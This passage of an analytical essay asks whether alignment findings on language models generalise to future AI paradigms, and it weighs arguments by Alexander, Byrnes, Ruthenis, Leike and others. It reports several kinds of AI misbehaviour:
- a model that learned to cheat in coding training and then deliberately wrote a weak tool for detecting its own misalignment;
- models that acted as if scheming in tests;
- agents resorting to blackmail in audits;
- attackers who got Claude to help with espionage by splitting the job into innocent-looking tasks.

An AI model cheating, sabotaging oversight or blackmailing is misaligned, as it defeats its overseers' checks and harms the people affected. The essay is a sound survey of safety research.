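In the first line, "prosaic" describes a recipe for training language models. In the second, it describes a much larger class of systems. That class would include a descendant of AlphaZero, which would have no kind character for the recipe to strengthen. The writer can fix the argument by saying that the recipe might align a pretrained language model, and would therefore help if transformative AI turns out to be one. Pessimists can also confuse the two meanings. Showing that RLHF would fail on a superhuman system doesn't show that prosaic alignment fails, because Christiano's bet also covers debate, iterated amplification and methods that nobody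 has thought of yet.

### Waiting for the next paradigm

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he warned that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. Yann LeCun replied on X that they first needed some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. Scott Alexander takes on a blunter version of this reply in his 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, where he calls it popular but doesn't quote anyone. It goes like this:

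1. Language models will never become AGI.
2. So AGI needs a new paradigm.
3. So AGI is a long way off.
4. So alignment work can wait.

Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but denies that this makes AGI distant. The next system may build on most of the same methods as current ones. He expects it to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. LeCun objects to language models but not to deep learning. Using the age rule, Alexander gives a 25% chance that something as important as the transformer arrives within three years, and a 25% chance that something as important as deep learning arrives within five.

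Alexander doesn't expect a long wait after the discovery either. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. A company willing to bet on a new method in 2030 could train a very large version almost immediately. This assumes the new method would run well on hardware bought for the old one, which Shah and colleagues doubt. Alexander is probably right if the successor resembles V-JEPA 2, which Meta built from transformers, but his argument is weaker if the successor differs more from current models.

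Even a long wait for the next paradigm wouldn't justify putting off safety work on it. Byrnes is as sure as anybody that language models won't reach superintelligence, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that the next paradigm is 5 to 25 years away. He points out that people routinely plan 25 years ahead for climate change, infrastructure and their own retirement. He also wants the safety work to happen while the new paradigm still looks irrelevant, because he expects at most two years between that stage and superintelligence.

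If language models will never become AGI, work that depends on them is worth less and work on other systems is worth more. A specialist in written reasoning who believes this has a reason to change projects but not to take a break. Alexander's point about ancestry also supports the prosaic bet more than the language-model bet. A system that shares only deep learning with today's models would still be a network that nobody fully understands, but it might lack the assistant character and the written reasoning, which came after deep learning.

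Byrnes describes a related mistake among people who campaign against AI. Their message is mostly about language models, so researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can say they dislike language models too and present themselves as allies. He says nearly all the researchers he can think of in this area describe their work in terms that sound like safety, such as "controllability" and "robustness", and he believes they are mostly sincere. But replacing the transformer doesn't address the concerns of campaigners who object to AI that nobody can control.

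### Good news about chat models

A November 2025 study by Anthropic and Redwood Research set off an argument about what a result on one model can show. The model learned to cheat in coding environments that Anthropic uses for training, and it began to misbehave in other ways too. When the team asked it to work on the study's code, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its own misalignment. Most of this misbehaviour went away if the team told the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

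Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. Vie McCoy, who tests models for weaknesses at OpenAI, wrote that the study "should update everyone quite seriously in the direction of alignment being solvable", because developers can avoid the link between cheating and malice. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, took the same study as evidence that misalignment is hard to avoid. He joked that, by McCoy's logic, developers need only tell a model that it's fine to disempower them. Mowshowitz thought the news was mixed. Developers can break this link, but it exists, and others like it are easy to create by accident.

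McCoy generalizes from one language model to language models in general, and then to alignment as a whole. The first step is reasonable because the training environments were real, but nothing supports the second. In reply to Habryka, McCoy made a narrower claim that is much easier to defend, that the method is useful "when we are trying to align LLMs via RL graders".

The study's three successful remedies differ in how widely they might apply. Developers can remove opportunities to cheat, which should help with any system that learns by reinforcement, including one that was never trained on text. They can make the RLHF safety training more varied, which is mainly useful for an assistant. Or they can tell the model that cheating is fine, which works only if it understands the sentence and has absorbed what people think of cheats. McCoy's optimism was about this last remedy, which depends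 most on the language-model bet. Removing opportunities to cheat applies most widely, but developers will struggle to remove them all once a system is better than they are at finding them.

In the same study, ordinary RLHF on chat-like requests made the model behave well in chats, but it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. If a good result in conversation can fail to carry over to the same model doing a different job, we should be slow to extend it to a different kind of AI.

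Grace Kind answered McCoy on 22 November 2025 in *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* Kind gives three reasons for doubt. Future systems may not be language models. Developers can skip alignment training or undo somebody else's. And a system made of well-behaved models can still do harm, as when attackers got Claude to help with espionage by splitting the job into small tasks that looked innocent. The last two problems would remain even if the language-model bet proved correct. Kind also sees some grounds for optimism. Aligned language models can help with alignment research, cheaper techniques will spread to more companies, and a model that coordinates a large job may have to see enough of it to notice that something is wrong.

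In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, by then at Anthropic, makes a more careful case for optimism by stating the premise that connects today's models to future ones, so readers who disagree can reject it. He relies on automated audits, in which one model tries to lead another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. Claude models improved a great deal on this measure over six months of 2025. Misbehaviour such as an agent resorting to blackmail fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. Leike finds this encouraging because he expects the first AI that can do alignment research as well as people to be "a bunch of incremental improvements to the existing models".

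*Alignment is proven tractable*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that most discussion before about 2022 assumed that nobody could convey human values to a computer, and that language models have overturned this assumption. The post carefully separates a tractable problem from a solved one, but is less careful about which AI systems its conclusion covers. Language models show that alignment is tractable for systems that learn from human writing, but anyone who builds a planner like LeCun's would still have to specify its goals.

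Results on chat models also matter regardless of what future AI looks like, because improvements such as better honesty are useful in the models people have now. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that nobody can wait for AI to solve alignment, because people will keep using AI for higher and higher stakes in the meantime.

### Almost no data

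In 2023, Thane Ruthenis argued on the Alignment Forum that current AI systems give us almost no data about how to align AGI. The argument starts from people, the only general intelligences we know, who can plot in secret and fight bitterly over small differences in values. Ruthenis agreed with the optimists that language models show no sign of a hidden planner of this kind, and concluded that they aren't on the way to being AGI. Similarly, nobody would study the computer-controlled enemies in a shooting game from around 2000 to learn how a language model works, even though people call both AI.

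The reasoning runs as follows:

1. An AGI could plot in secret, and language models can't.
2. So they are different classes of system.
3. So findings about language models tell us almost nothing about AGI.

Two systems can differ in the respect that worries Ruthenis most and still come from the same kind of training, in which case whatever the training causes will show up in both. Ruthenis also mentioned networks that classify handwritten digits. These are a better comparison than the game enemies because they are trained, but the evidence from trained networks counts against the argument. Researchers found neurons with several unrelated meanings first in image classifiers and later in language models, and steering works on Mamba as well as on transformers. In the discussion, Ruthenis accepted that we can learn something about the biases of gradient descent from current training. Ruthenis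 was also confident that very large image classifiers would be safe for the same reasons as language models, which is itself an inference from one kind of network to another.

One of Ruthenis's replies describes a tribe that adopts a stray puppy from a technologically advanced city. The puppy grows up loyal, so the tribe decides that the city's rulers must be friendly too, though the rulers are already planning to clear the area. The analogy is a good answer to anyone who expects AGI to have good motives because chatbots are polite, but a poor one to someone who studies how cheating spreads during reinforcement learning, because the next system may well be trained that way too.

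"Almost no data" is also vague, and one commenter supplied a number. The question was whether AI could greatly speed up science without dangerous goals of its own, and the commenter thought language models were evidence in favour at between 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1. Someone who started at 50% would move to between 60% and 67%. That's a small change, but small changes can add up. Five independent findings at 1.5 to 1 would multiply the odds by

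1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6

and take the same person from 50% to 88%. Findings on closely related models are far from independent, so the real total would be much lower.

Ruthenis also predicted that language models, however large, would stay harmless and unable to make great discoveries, because the same missing ability explained both limits. That prediction looks much worse after a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find and tests in which leading models behaved as if they were scheming. But it covered only models trained as they were in 2023. Ruthenis warned that a developer might remove both limits with one small improvement and still believe that language models were safe. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may have been such an improvement, so the warning has held up better than the prediction.

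Despite these objections, a finding about language models is still evidence about AGI to the extent that AGI will share whatever caused the finding. For example, a chatbot's politeness comes mostly from human text and assistant training, so it is only weak evidence about a system that had neither.

### Granting a change and then ignoring it

Byrnes estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that probably more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He complains that many of them will agree, if asked, that AI methods could change a lot before then, but answer every other question as if they won't. He doesn't estimate how many do this.

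His evidence is a list of organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and one visit to the Alignment Forum, where he had to scroll through 20 posts to find one that didn't depend on language models. If a share s of all posts depend on them, the chance of seeing 20 in a row is s²⁰, which is 36% if s is 95%, 12% if it is 90% and 1% if it is 80%. One visit therefore suggests a large majority, but can't distinguish 95% from 90%. Besides, people may write about language models because those are the systems they can experiment on, without expecting them to become superintelligent.

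The mistake he describes is real, though, and it is easy to make. Suppose a policy researcher gives a 30% chance that a new paradigm will produce the first superintelligence. Someone asks whether governments could keep AI under control by monitoring the largest data centres. The researcher pictures a few companies training language models and says there's a 90% chance that it would work. If the new paradigm needed very few chips, as Byrnes expects, the chance might be only 10% in that case. The answer should then have been

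0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

The researcher believed the 30% but never used it. One remedy is to include it in the calculation. Another is to say "90%, if it's a language model", which is respectable because people have to assume something to get any work done.

Google DeepMind's safety paper is a fair counterexample to the charge. Shah and colleagues list the continuation of the current paradigm as one of five assumptions. The others are that AI won't stop improving at human level, that nobody knows how soon it will get there, that AI may speed up its own development, and that its abilities won't jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow smoothly. They also use these assumptions to decide what to leave out. For example, their plan doesn't directly address systems that reason so powerfully while in use that their goals change. They think current models are much too weak at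 this kind of reasoning, and that stronger ones may need significant architectural innovation. They want developers to keep measuring this ability so they can tell when the risk becomes plausible.

Postponing a risk in this way works only if there is time to react. Byrnes thinks a single training run might take the new paradigm from obscurity to superintelligence, in which case a plan to respond later is hardly better than no plan. The first comment on his post argues that the transition would be slower. Early versions of a new method would be weak, developers could combine them with language models, and somebody would run them on an enormous cluster long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter estimates that AlphaZero would need roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from skilled at Go to far beyond any human. That leaves some time for warning,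 though a company with spare data centres could supply the extra computation quickly. Byrnes and DeepMind therefore disagree mainly about speed, and DeepMind has not overlooked the possibility that the paradigm might change.

### What critics of prosaic alignment are criticising

John Wentworth's December 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, opens with the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that's where the light is. Wentworth had hoped the field would settle on a productive paradigm, and wrote that this hope was "basically dead". In the discussion that followed, one critic described prosaic alignment as a whole category of work that makes no progress on the hard problems.

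Someone who partly agreed with the critic defended interpretability, arguing that it might be in the same position as GPT-2 in 2019, when nobody could tell whether the model's stories about unicorns were a first step towards AGI or just an amusement. The critic was fairly sympathetic, but didn't count interpretability as prosaic alignment because its culture and mindset were so different. By Christiano's definition it certainly can be, since it studies trained neural networks, and his own project at ARC is an attempt to explain them. The critic seems to have used "prosaic alignment" to mean the usual work on chatbots. Even if that work is as bad as the critic thinks, this wouldn't weaken the case for the broad bet.

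One of the critic's tests is whether a piece of work will still be relevant after several changes that nobody can predict yet. This is architecture risk, and it is a much bigger problem for the language-model bet than for the prosaic one. It is a serious objection to a monitor that reads written reasoning, but a weak one to debate, which researchers have already moved from images to text. The joke about the streetlight, that researchers look where it is easy to look, also applies mostly to the language-model bet, because chat models are easy to study now. Studying what is easy does occasionally produce something useful. In 2017 that meant Atari games, and RLHF came out of work on them.

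The critic's other complaint applies to both bets. The defender listed four more promising lines of work: deliberately misaligned models, the study of how networks generalise, reward models that withstand heavy optimisation, and oversight of work that people can't easily check. The critic considered all of them basically useless for aligning AI significantly smarter than people, apart from some theory about generalisation and some value as political propaganda. If the critic is right, the problem would be just as serious for a chatbot that satisfied all six assumptions as for a descendant of AlphaZero. It would also undermine the core of the prosaic bet, since both iterated amplification and DeepMind's plan depend on overseeing work that people can't check unaided.

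But the critic offered little argument for this verdict in the exchange. Another participant couldn't see how oversight research could be useless if people hand alignment research to AI, because they would need some way to check the results. The complaint about relevance is better supported, and it doesn't undermine most of the broad bet.

### Three questions to ask of a paper

A paper's title rarely says which bet it makes, but three questions usually settle the matter:

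1. What must a system be like for the method to work on it?
2. What kind of system are the conclusions about?
3. If the conclusions cover more systems than the method does, what evidence or assumption fills the gap?

In a 2026 study, Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to test whether OpenAI's o3 sided with its grader or its developer. Their method needs a system that picks up beliefs by reading and then acts on them. It might work on a diffusion language model or one with recurrent depth, because the measurement doesn't depend on the order in which the model writes or on whether anyone can read its reasoning. It wouldn't work on AlphaZero, which can't read. The method therefore relies on a fairly mild version of the language-model bet.

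The study's main conclusion stays close to what the team measured, because it is about what reinforcement learning did to one model over one training run. Even a claim about all language models would need more support, since the attempted replication on Olmo 3 found no effect.

The broader worry behind the study is that any system that learns by reinforcement might come to pursue the score itself, like the profit-maximising company Christiano imagined in 2016. Someone who cites the o3 result as evidence for that has moved to the prosaic bet and needs more evidence, because o3 is a language model. The toy model in which varied training favours reward-seeking helps a little, because nothing in it depends on language. An experiment on an agent that has never seen human text, and so has never read about graders, would help more. Researchers could train the agent on games that display two scores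 which nearly always agree, reward it for only one of them, and then see which score it tries to raise when they differ. They could repeat this at several points in training, as Højmark and colleagues did, to see whether the agent follows the rewarded score more closely as training goes on.
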